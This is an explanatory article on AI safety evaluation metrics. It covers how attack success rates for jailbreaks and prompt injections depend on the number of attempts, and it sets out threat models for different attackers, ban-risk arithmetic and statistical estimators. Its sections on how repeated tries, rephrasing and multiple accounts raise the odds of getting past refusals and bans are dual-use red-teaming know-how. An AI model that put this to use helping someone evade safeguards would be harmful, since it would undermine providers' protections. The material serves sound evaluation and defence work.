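# Matching AI Safety Metrics to the Attacker's Persistence and Budget

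## What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage that usually summarizes the results of red teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave. Much of this testing looks for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as answering a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. Readers tend to treat the ASR as a fixed property of the system.

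An attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had. A model that answers 2% of harmful requests when testers ask once may answer half of them when testers ask a hundred times. Both figures can be correct, because they describe attackers with different levels of persistence.

### Goals, attempts and judges

A goal is one harmful outcome the attacker wants, usually one request in a test set. An attempt is one try at a goal. It produces one response or one agent run, which a judge marks as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. An attempt can use several target calls, which are queries to the system under attack. For example, if the attacker sends six messages and the judge looks only at the final answer, that is one attempt and six target calls. The attack budget is the most the attacker can use, measured in attempts, target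 calls, computation, money or hours.

The simplest ASR allows one attempt per goal. For example, *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of models in several languages, defines ASR as the share of requests for which the model's response fulfils the malicious intent, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Testers can miscount attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of coding agents that treated every unit test (a small automatic check of a program) within one submission as a separate attempt. Two invented agents that each passed 40% of their unit tests then scored 0.976 and 1.000, only because the first had ten unit tests and the second had five. A safety tester who counted each message of one conversation as an attempt would make the same kind of mistake. Agents also change files, accounts and databases as they work. The standard formulas for repeated trials assume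 that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so testers have to reset the environment between attempts.

### Why a model can refuse once and comply the next time

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so less likely tokens come up more often. If the opening words of a refusal have a 98% chance of being drawn, about two responses in a hundred will start some other way, and each later token depends on that start.

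Refusals are especially vulnerable to this because safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2.0. On average, about 92% of the responses were still refusals. Yet for 14.5% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal. Temperature 2.0 is far above ordinary settings, and a response that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful, so these figures illustrate the mechanism better than they measure everyday risk.

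*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at ordinary settings, using 876 harmful requests with no attack added. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one label. In the one model examined more closely, responses were by far the least stable for requests about copyrighted text and nearly the same every time for requests about self-harm.

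Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. At that setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests still changed label between runs. Some of those changes came from the judge changing its verdict, but the models' own output can vary too. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the main cause to the load on the server, which the user does not control. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks.

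Sending the same request repeatedly can raise the measured attack success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, at temperature 0.8. Another language model judged whether each response refused the request and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. This judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found a success on half of the requests. The true figure may be lower than half, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and a hundred responses also give a judge a hundred chances to err. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls such cases "concealed risk", meaning that the request looks safe under a single deterministic answer but fails in at least one of k samples.

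### One set of data, four rates

Suppose a tester pursues five goals and makes four attempts at each. The results below are invented.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |
| C | no | no | yes | no | 1 of 4 |
| D | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 4 |
| E | no | no | no | no | 0 of 4 |

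A tester who stopped after the first column would report a one-shot rate (ASR@1) of 2 goals out of 5, or 40%. The mean rate per attempt uses every cell and is 9 successes in 20 attempts, or 45%. It estimates the same thing with less noise (the four columns individually give 40%, 40%, 60% and 40%). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers on AI agents give only the one-attempt rate, often from a single run, which is equivalent to one column here.

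ASR@k is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here ASR@4 is 80%, since all four attempts failed only on goal E. This rate fits an attacker who uses a best-of-n strategy, making k attempts and keeping any success. The all-of-k rate is the share of goals on which every one of k attempts succeeds. Here it is 20%, since all four attempts succeeded only on goal A.

A paper could therefore report the same twenty results as a success rate of 20%, 40%, 45% or 80%. An attacker with one chance should expect about 45%. The 80% rate applies to an attacker who has four chances and needs only one to work. The all-of-k rate matters to someone who needs an attack to work every time, such as a person who plans to pass it on to others.

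Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for the strict rule in *The Great Pretender*. They say that a jailbreak that works once in ten tries succeeded by luck, and that counting it inflates published success rates. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. But their repetitions mostly re-ran the judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so they were largely measuring the judge's inconsistency. Their result is a good reason to distrust single verdicts, but not to discard an attack that really works one time in ten, because a persistent attacker will make the ten tries.

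### Where ASR@k comes from

The any-success rule came to AI safety from research on generating computer programs, where it began as a way to state a budget. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that turned plain-language descriptions of program steps into code. The system was scored by "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials, where one trial meant compiling and running one candidate program. The system's first guess solved about a quarter of the problems, and the best method solved 44.7% with 100 trials.

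*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the idea standard under the name pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passes its unit tests. The paper also gave an unbiased way to estimate pass@k. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Difficulty varied widely between problems. On three examples in the paper, a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A programmer who sampled once would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the last problem, but 100 independent samples would include a passing program about 39% of the time.

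This helps the programmer, because the tests show which of the hundred programs works and the rest can be discarded. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result when an "oracle" that knows the tests picks the best sample, and they also measured results without one. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen, so most of the benefit of retrying came from being able to check the samples against the tests.

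ASR@k is the same calculation, except that the attacker is the one who benefits from a success. The attacker generates the responses, throws away the refusals and keeps whatever works. Telling a refusal from an answer takes no expertise, so the attacker often has something close to Chen and colleagues' oracle. But when a wrong answer looks just like a right one to a non-expert, ASR@k probably overstates how much retrying helps, because the attacker can't tell which response to keep, as the 44.5% figure suggests.

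The all-of-k rate has a precedent in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on customer-service tasks. Because a shop needs an agent that handles refunds reliably, the paper introduced pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. A safeguard also has to work every time. The equivalent of pass^k for refusals is the share of goals on which the model resists all k attempts, which is 1 minus ASR@k.

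### What the rate is an estimate of

If the same data can yield 20% or 80%, a reader needs to know which quantity in the world the testers were after. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and the figure that a study produces is an estimate of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the estimand of an ASR is. They start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and give it three parts:

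- The success criterion defines which responses count as the undesirable behaviour. The judge is only a stand-in for it, often a poor one.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the testers care about. The test set stands in for it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The choice made for each part must be defensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that a tester could define misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but irrelevant to safety. The goal distribution matters just as much, because a system may do well on requests that real users send to a deployed system and badly on requests that researchers invent, or the reverse.

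The definition of an ASR also needs an aggregation rule, such as "one attempt" or "any of k", because the judge assesses single attempts while the ASR usually concerns goals. Changing the rule changes the estimand, even if the model, requests and judge stay the same. The same name can refer to different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for goals on which any attack variant succeeds, while another used it for the score of the single best variant across all goals.

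Chouldechova and colleagues use a comparison with medicine. Imagine a trial that reports 65% survival after two years on a new treatment and 40% survival after three years on the standard one. These figures don't show which treatment is better, and recruiting more patients would not help, because they measure survival over different periods. Comparing one system's ASR@100 with another's ASR@1 has the same defect, and Chouldechova and colleagues document published comparisons of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, extends the warning to multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker spreads the request over several turns of a conversation. Single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates measure different quantities, so the survey warns against joining them into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match.

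### The chance of success on one goal

For a single goal, simple arithmetic connects the one-shot rate to ASR@k. Let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt at this goal succeeds. Suppose p stays the same throughout and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

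1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is p^k.

The formula holds for one goal at a time. Applied to the invented table's mean rate of 45%, it gives 91% for four attempts, but the table shows 80%. The mean doesn't show that goal A needs no retries or that retries on goal E achieve nothing. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends computing the figure for each task first and then averaging.

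Independence can also fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) covers the case where all attempts share some hidden state. Suppose a filter blocks every attempt at a goal on half of all days, and p is 0.02 on the other days. The average p is 0.01, but an attacker who makes 90 attempts on one randomly chosen day succeeds 42% of the time, while the formula with p = 0.01 predicts 60%. An adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt based on earlier responses, also breaks the independence assumption, because p may rise over successive attempts.

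Where the assumptions hold, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises quickly with repeated attempts. At p = 0.01, that chance is 1% with one attempt, about 10% with ten, about 50% with 69, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400.

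## Describing the attacker and deriving the number of attempts

An attack success rate means little until the tester has written down who is attacking. Four questions cover most of that description:

- What does the attacker need: one harmful answer, a technique that works every time, or successes in bulk?
- How often can the attacker try?
- What does the attacker learn from a failure?
- What stops the attacker?

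The attacker's need determines how to combine attempts into a rate, and their opportunities and obstacles determine k, the number of attempts to count. What they learn from failures determines how the tester should attack. Testing with a static attack set, a fixed list that testers replay unchanged, reasonably approximates an attacker who learns nothing from a refusal, but it understates what an adaptive attacker can do.

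### Six attackers

The table applies these questions to five kinds of people who attack a system directly and to the sender of prompt injections. The attempt counts are illustrative. A provider can replace the first two with counts from its own logs by checking how many times users reword a refused request before giving up.

| Attacker | Need | Attempts per goal | Learns from a failure | Stopped by | Metric |
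|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | An answer to a passing question | 1 | Nothing | Loss of interest | ASR@1 |
| User who rephrases | One answer | 2 to 5 | That this wording failed | Impatience | ASR@5, with a new wording each time |
| Motivated individual | One answer | Tens to hundreds | Which approaches come closer | Bans, fatigue, limited skill | ASR@100, with adaptive attempts |
| Automated script | One answer, or as many as possible | Thousands | Often only that it failed | Rate limits and bans | ASR@k, with k derived from the ban risk; the mean rate if volume matters |
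| Funded team | A technique that works reliably | Thousands, many of them on its own copies of open models | A great deal | Time and money | ASR@k at a large budget for the search; the all-of-k rate for the technique it finds |
| Sender of prompt injections | One victim, or many | 1 per victim, with many victims | Usually nothing | Filters and software updates | Mean rate per victim, and the chance of at least one victim |

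Each wording of a request has its own p, so a user who rephrases is not drawing repeatedly from one distribution. If three wordings succeed with probability 1%, 1% and 20%, a user who tries all three succeeds about 22% of the time, compared with 3% for a user who sends the first wording three times. To estimate ASR@5 for a user who rephrases, a tester should write five wordings of each request instead of sampling five responses to a single wording.

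For the motivated individual, the tester also has to choose an attack that suits the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, allowing each the same number of calls to the target model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, an attack that used a second model to plan each step succeeded on 60.5% of 200 harmful requests within five calls, while one that only sent random variations of the request succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, random variation did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for the planned attack. A tester who chose the attack that did better at five calls would therefore understate the risk from someone who makes 100.

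An automated script's attacks may be no more sophisticated than those of the casual user who wrote it, but it can make many more attempts. A funded team can develop attacks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and try only the best ones on the real target, so the target's provider sees only a small part of the search. Someone who sends prompt injections normally never sees the agent's response, so they have to write the message in advance without knowing whether it will work.

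### Rating an attacker's effort

The laboratories that certify smart cards, operating systems and similar products already have a standard way to describe attackers. Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, scores the effort behind an attack on five factors:

- **Time:** 0 points for up to a day, rising to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise:** 0 for a layman, 8 for several experts in different fields.
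- **Knowledge of the product:** 0 for public information, 11 for design secrets that only a few people know.
- **Window of opportunity:** 0 for unlimited access, 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or at least a hundred samples of the product.
- **Equipment:** 0 for standard tools, 9 for several kinds of purpose-built equipment.

Evaluators add up the points. A total below 10 means an attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out the attack, 14 to 19 means it takes "Moderate" potential, and 25 or more means "Beyond High". If a developer says a product resists Moderate attackers, the product fails if even one working attack scores 19 or less. Motivation gets no points because evaluators have trouble turning it into a probability or a price. They treat it as a reason an attacker would spend more on the five factors.

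The scale separates some of the profiles well. A motivated individual with some security experience who spends two weeks on the attack scores 5, which is Basic. A team of specialists from several fields who work for four months with specialised equipment scores 25. But the automated script scores about the same as the casual user, because Common Criteria adds no points for the first day. A script can make thousands of attempts in that day, and for a language model the number of attempts matters more than the number of days.

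A deeper mismatch is that an attack in this scheme normally either works or doesn't, whereas attacks on language models often succeed by chance. The methodology leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of its basic model, though evaluators may adjust a rating for them. It also states that its point values have no mathematical proof behind them, and that several weaknesses with high individual scores can together produce a lower overall rating.

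The factors still make a good checklist, partly because attackers can trade one for another. Expertise can replace time, and a freely distributed tool can replace expertise. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), distinguishes finding an attack from exploiting it once someone has published a script. Discovering a jailbreak may take hundreds of attempts, while copying it from a forum may take one. A threat model should therefore list the discoverer and the copier as separate attackers with different values of k.

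### Any, all or the mean

Some attackers need only one leak. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon needs to get them only once, and later refusals don't undo the leak. ASR@k fits this case because it ignores failed attempts, which don't matter to this attacker. But it is informative only if the attacker can really make k attempts, because a large enough k makes almost every system look equally bad. At 400 attempts, a goal with p = 0.01 has a success rate of 98% and a goal with p = 0.05 has one of nearly 100%. At 20 attempts, the rates are 18% and 64%.

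Other attackers need a technique that works every time. Monteuuis and colleagues designed their strict rule, Consistency for Attack Success, for this case, because a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once. They tested it with four automated attacks, five open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two sizes of the judge model Llama Guard 3. They applied the rule during both search and evaluation. The search program tried variants of a request and accepted one only after k harmful verdicts in a row, and the judge then assessed the accepted prompt k more times in the evaluation.

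With a search threshold of one verdict, the most successful attack scored 96% when the evaluation also needed one verdict, and 80% when it needed ten. Raising the search threshold from one verdict to ten added 12 to 30 percentage points to the share of prompts that later passed ten out of ten. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout.

These percentages are rough. The paper gives the size of the evaluation set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, and with ten prompts a single changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. The results also depend heavily on the judge. In one configuration, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 cut the ten-verdict rate from 86% to 32%. The strict rule is so sensitive because a judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times out of ten only about 60% of the time. A tester who wants the all-of-k rate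 therefore needs a fresh response for each repetition and a very consistent judge.

All-of-k also suits only some attackers, because many can retry. Reliability matters when a failure has serious consequences, such as alerting the provider, triggering a ban or spoiling an action that the attacker can't repeat. It also matters to someone who builds a jailbreak into a product for customers who won't retry.

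The strict rule also does not protect against an attacker who searches patiently. In the experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, the random-variation attack could try up to 10,000 candidates per request. If one candidate in a thousand works reliably, a search of that size will almost certainly find one. Describing the funded team in the table therefore requires both rules, any-of-k for its search and all-of-k for the candidate it finds.

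The mean rate fits attackers whose harm grows with volume, such as people who produce scam messages or abusive images. If 2% of 10,000 attempts succeed, the attacker gets 200 successes, and it may not matter which requests they came from. The mean doesn't depend on k, so it is easy to compare between tests. But it doesn't show how successes are distributed across goals. A mean of 2% could come from a system where each of 100 goals has p = 0.02, or from one where attacks always succeed on two goals and never on the other 98. For an attacker with 100 attempts per goal, the first system has an ASR@100 of 87% and the second 2%.

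The same attacker can require different rules for different goals. An attacker whose script collects both weapons instructions and spam needs one success for the weapons instructions and thousands for the spam, so a single rate across both goals would not describe either risk.

### How password research sets the number of guesses

Password researchers faced the same problem earlier and solved it by tying the metric to a limit on guesses. They distinguish two attackers. An online guesser types passwords into a login page, and the server limits the number of tries. An offline guesser has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on private hardware, limited only by time and computing power.

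In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users, which Yahoo's servers had scrambled so that only their frequencies remained. He measured the success of an online attacker with the β-success-rate, the expected share of accounts that an attacker opens with at most β guesses per account. This equals the share of users who chose one of the β most popular passwords. The most common password covered 1.08% of accounts. The β-success-rate is close to ASR@k, with β in place of k.

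For the offline attacker, Bonneau reversed the calculation and asked how many guesses per account it takes to open a given share of accounts. Opening half of them would take roughly two million guesses per account, according to a model Bonneau fitted to the data.

Bonneau also converts these results into bits. Passwords have 10 bits of security against an attack if the attack does as well as it would against values chosen at random from 2^10 (1,024) equally likely ones. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The science of password guessing* (2012), a blog summary of the work, reports that passwords provide about 5 to 10 bits against an attacker with 1 to 100 guesses. At 10 bits, an attacker with 100 guesses per account compromises about one account in ten. The same passwords provided about 22 bits against the offline attack on half of the accounts. Bonneau concluded that no single success level describes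 every attack, and recommended plotting the whole curve.

The study also shows that a few outliers can make an average misleading. In a leaked set of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, more than twenty users appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Those few accounts push the average number of guesses per account above 2^106, even though many of the other passwords are easy to guess. The average number of attempts before a jailbreak succeeds is misleading for the same reason, because a few goals that the attacker never achieves can dominate it.

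The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on one account, after which the service must disable that method. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The limit is 10 for a PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device.

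Limiting how fast an attacker can guess protects much less than limiting the total number of guesses. In a worked example from Common Criteria, users pick a code of at least four digits with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failure, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes indefinitely, or 60 an hour. Finding the code takes 2,513 guesses on average, so the lock delays success by about 42 hours on average. The attack scores a single point for this.

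An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home closely resembles the offline password guesser, since no server counts the attempts. The comparison with online guessing is weaker. A limit on password guesses applies to the victim's account, so the attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. AI providers limit the attacker's own account, and the attacker may be able to open another. A login server can also tell when a guess is wrong, whereas an AI provider has to infer which refused requests came from attackers, because legitimate users such as nurses and novelists get refusals too. Finally, repeating a wrong password is useless, but a model may answer a request it has just refused, and the wording of a refusal can help an attacker improve the next attempt.

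### What AI providers limit

AI providers publish rate limits, but these rarely determine k for a text attack. An account limited to 60 requests a minute, for example, can still send 86,400 a day. OpenAI limits the number of requests and tokens per minute and per day on its API, the interface through which programs call its models, citing fair access and server load. It says the limits apply to organisations and projects, not to individual users. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes a similar system, with per-minute limits for each organisation that rise through three standard tiers.

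Bans matter more. OpenAI can warn account holders who try to bypass its safeguards, and permanently close their accounts if violations continue. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks that currently cover suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. If an organisation's requests repeatedly cross a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. It cuts off access if those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. If developers attach an identifier to each of their users, OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

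Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as a ground for a ban and bases warnings to API customers on account-wide thresholds. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of Gemini API traffic, followed by an email, temporary limits, suspension or, as a last resort, closure. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* states that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which makes a disposable account less convenient.

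These policies list sanctions but don't give the probability of each, and readers can't calculate it from the published totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. But the total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and doesn't show how many attackers escaped. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Like the NIST limit, a stricter ban rule stops more attackers but also locks out more legitimate users.

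### From ban risk to number of attempts

A simple model turns the risk of a ban into a success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure brings a ban with probability h. The attacker stops at the first success or the first ban. Let S be the chance of succeeding before a ban. Either the first attempt works, with probability p, or it fails without a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − h), and the attacker is back at the start. So

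S = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + h − ph).

With p = 0.01 and h = 0.05, S is 17%. An attacker with ten accounts fails only if the provider bans all ten before any of them succeeds, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^10, or 84%. The table shows other ban risks for the same goal.

| Ban risk per failure (h) | Average attempts per account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
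|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the provider bans every account after its first failed attempt, but an attacker with ten accounts still succeeds 10% of the time. Making new accounts hard to get can therefore matter as much as detecting attacks.

For difficult goals, where p is much smaller than h, k can be set to about 1/h per account, because S is close to the success rate of an attacker with 1/h attempts. A 5% ban risk corresponds to about ASR@20 for one account and ASR@200 for ten. But a ban ends the attacker's work on every goal at once. An ASR@20 over 100 goals describes an attacker who can make 2,000 attempts, which takes about 100 accounts at this ban risk. An attacker with one account has to choose one goal or spread about 20 attempts across several.

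Real providers seem to act on thresholds more than on single failures, and the model extends to that case. Let h be the chance that the provider flags a failed attempt, and suppose that the provider bans the account at the tenth flag. The attacker loses only if ten flags arrive before the first success, which has probability (1 − S)^10. The result is again 84%, so an attacker has as much opportunity with one account under a ten-flag threshold as with ten accounts under an immediate ban.

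The model assumes that p and h stay constant and that accounts are independent. An adaptive attacker raises p over time and may also learn to avoid flags. But a provider that links accounts through payment details can ban all ten together. Some safeguards affect p instead of h. For example, OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs extra checks, and the user never sees a response that fails them. A tester who queries the AI model without those checks will overestimate p.

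Bans work differently against attackers who want many successes, because a ban after one success still prevents later ones. If every attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a ban, whether it succeeds or not, an account lasts 20 attempts on average. A technique that works 90% of the time yields about 18 successes per account, and one that works 1% of the time yields 0.2.

Outside testers can rarely observe h. A provider can estimate it by running known attacks from test accounts and recording which failed attempts its monitoring flags. Without such data, a tester can report ASR@k for several values of k and state the ban risk each value would correspond to. If the provider has exempted the tester's account from bans, h = 0, and the resulting ASR@1000 applies to ordinary attackers only if they could also make a thousand attempts.

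### One message, many victims

Someone who sends prompt injections avoids most of these limits by attacking many people once each. Password guessers do the same when they try the most popular password on every account. A cap of 100 failures per account doesn't stop them, because each account records at most one failure.

Suppose someone sends one message to 1,000 inboxes, each read by an AI agent, and the message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each agent. The expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

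Independence is plausible for passwords, because people mostly choose them separately, but doubtful for identical messages to agents that may share the same model, instructions and filters. In the extreme case, the message works on every agent or on none, so there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 victims and a 99.9% chance of none. The expected number of victims is still one. In an intermediate case, the inboxes use ten different agent setups, with 100 inboxes each, and the message works on all or none of the inboxes in a setup. The chance of at least one victim is then about 1%, and a successful attack usually has 100 victims. Random sampling and differences in what the agents are doing make outcomes more independent, so for identical messages the true chance of at least one victim probably lies somewhere between 0.1% and 63%.

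A tester can narrow this range by sending the same message to several setups, with several runs and user tasks in each. If successes are spread evenly, the independent figure may be close. If they all come from one setup, the tester needs to add more setups, because more runs on that one won't show how the others would respond. The average rate is enough to predict the number of victims over many campaigns, but a company whose 1,000 employees all use the same agent also needs to know the chance that one message will compromise hundreds of them on the same day.

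## Estimating success within k attempts from test data

Once a threat model supplies a value of k, a tester can estimate ASR@k by making exactly k attempts at each goal and counting the goals with at least one success. This is correct on average but wasteful, because a goal with one success in 20 attempts counts the same as a goal with 19. The method that Chen and colleagues devised for scoring generated programs uses the counts as well, and it works for attacks without any change:

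1. Make n attempts at each goal, where n is at least k.
2. Count the successes, c.
3. Compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for each goal, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
4. Average the results over the goals.

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate success within up to 100.

### Deriving the formula

The formula gives the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n recorded ones include at least one success. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only attempts from the n − c failures. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of picks with no success, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share with at least one.

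Suppose 2 of 20 test attempts at a goal succeeded, and the attacker can make k = 5 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 attempts from the 20, and 8,568 of them include neither success. The estimated chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%. If fewer than k test attempts failed, every set of k attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 100%.

If the tester picks k independent attempts without looking at the results, the probability that at least one succeeded is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success therefore has the same expected value, and it is less noisy than the result from a single set. For a goal with p = 0.01 and k = 100, the standard deviation of this estimate is 48 percentage points with 100 attempts and about 30 with 200.

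The same counting gives the all-of-k rate. Of the C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate for one goal is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the all-of-5 estimate is 55.3%.

In both formulas n must be the number of whole, independent attempts, not of unit tests or messages within one attempt.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k biases the estimate downward. For 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, it gives 41.0% instead of 44.7%.

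On average, the shortcut underestimates the chance of success. For a goal with p = 0.1, it gives the true value of 41.0% when a batch of 20 contains exactly 2 successes, but the count varies between batches. With 1 success the shortcut gives 22.6%, and with 3 it gives 55.6%. Those two average only 39.1%, because the curve flattens as p rises, so one success too few lowers the estimate more than one too many raises it. Over all possible batches, the shortcut averages 37.8%. The bias is worse when n is close to k. For a goal with p = 0.01 and 100 test attempts, the shortcut's estimate of success within 100 attempts averages about 47%, while the true figure is 63%.

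The shortcut for the all-of-k rate, (c/n)^k, overestimates it. For 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, the shortcut gives 59.0% instead of 55.3%. Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so one recorded success can count several times.

The second error is to pool all the goals before applying the formula. The first section's invented results, with four attempts at each of five goals, show both errors at k = 2.

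| Goal | Successes | Correct estimate of ASR@2 | Shortcut for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 100% | 94% |
| C | 1 of 4 | 50% | 44% |
| D | 1 of 4 | 50% | 44% |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 60% | 56% |

Pooling the goals gives a mean of 45% and an estimate of 1 − 0.55², or 70%, instead of 60%.

Running more attempts per goal reduces the shortcut's error but not the error from pooling goals. Two systems with the same mean rate can differ widely in ASR@100, as the pair with a 2% mean in the previous section shows. Converting a published mean rate into ASR@k therefore requires knowing how p varies between goals.

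The same thing happens in real models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2, collecting 49 responses to each request at each of 49 decoding settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, yet the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically zero to a small probability, which 49 attempts are enough to exploit. Applying the single-goal formula to a mean of 20% would give more than 99.9% at each of those settings, which would hide the rise.

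Milletarì and Kundu report the reverse case in tests of business tasks. Further training raised Qwen-3.8-27B's mean success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five groups of tasks, but barely changed how often it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. The training had apparently made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do.

The best settings for an attacker can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one small version of Codex had its highest success rate at a temperature of 0.2 when given one attempt and at 0.8 when given 100. If attackers can set the temperature, estimating ASR@100 from responses at 0.2 may understate their success rate.

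### How uncertain the estimate is

An estimate of ASR@k varies because another batch of attempts at the same goals would give different counts, and another set of goals would include easier or harder ones. If the tester cares only about the goals tested, the only uncertainty comes from the attempts, and enough attempts can make it as small as the tester likes. But if those goals represent a larger population of harmful requests, the choice of goals adds uncertainty that remains however many attempts the tester makes at them.

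A common mistake is to treat every attempt as independent evidence. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each model five times per problem. An interval that treated a model's 495 runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, because five runs on one problem reveal little about other problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted fixed differences in difficulty between problems as random noise.

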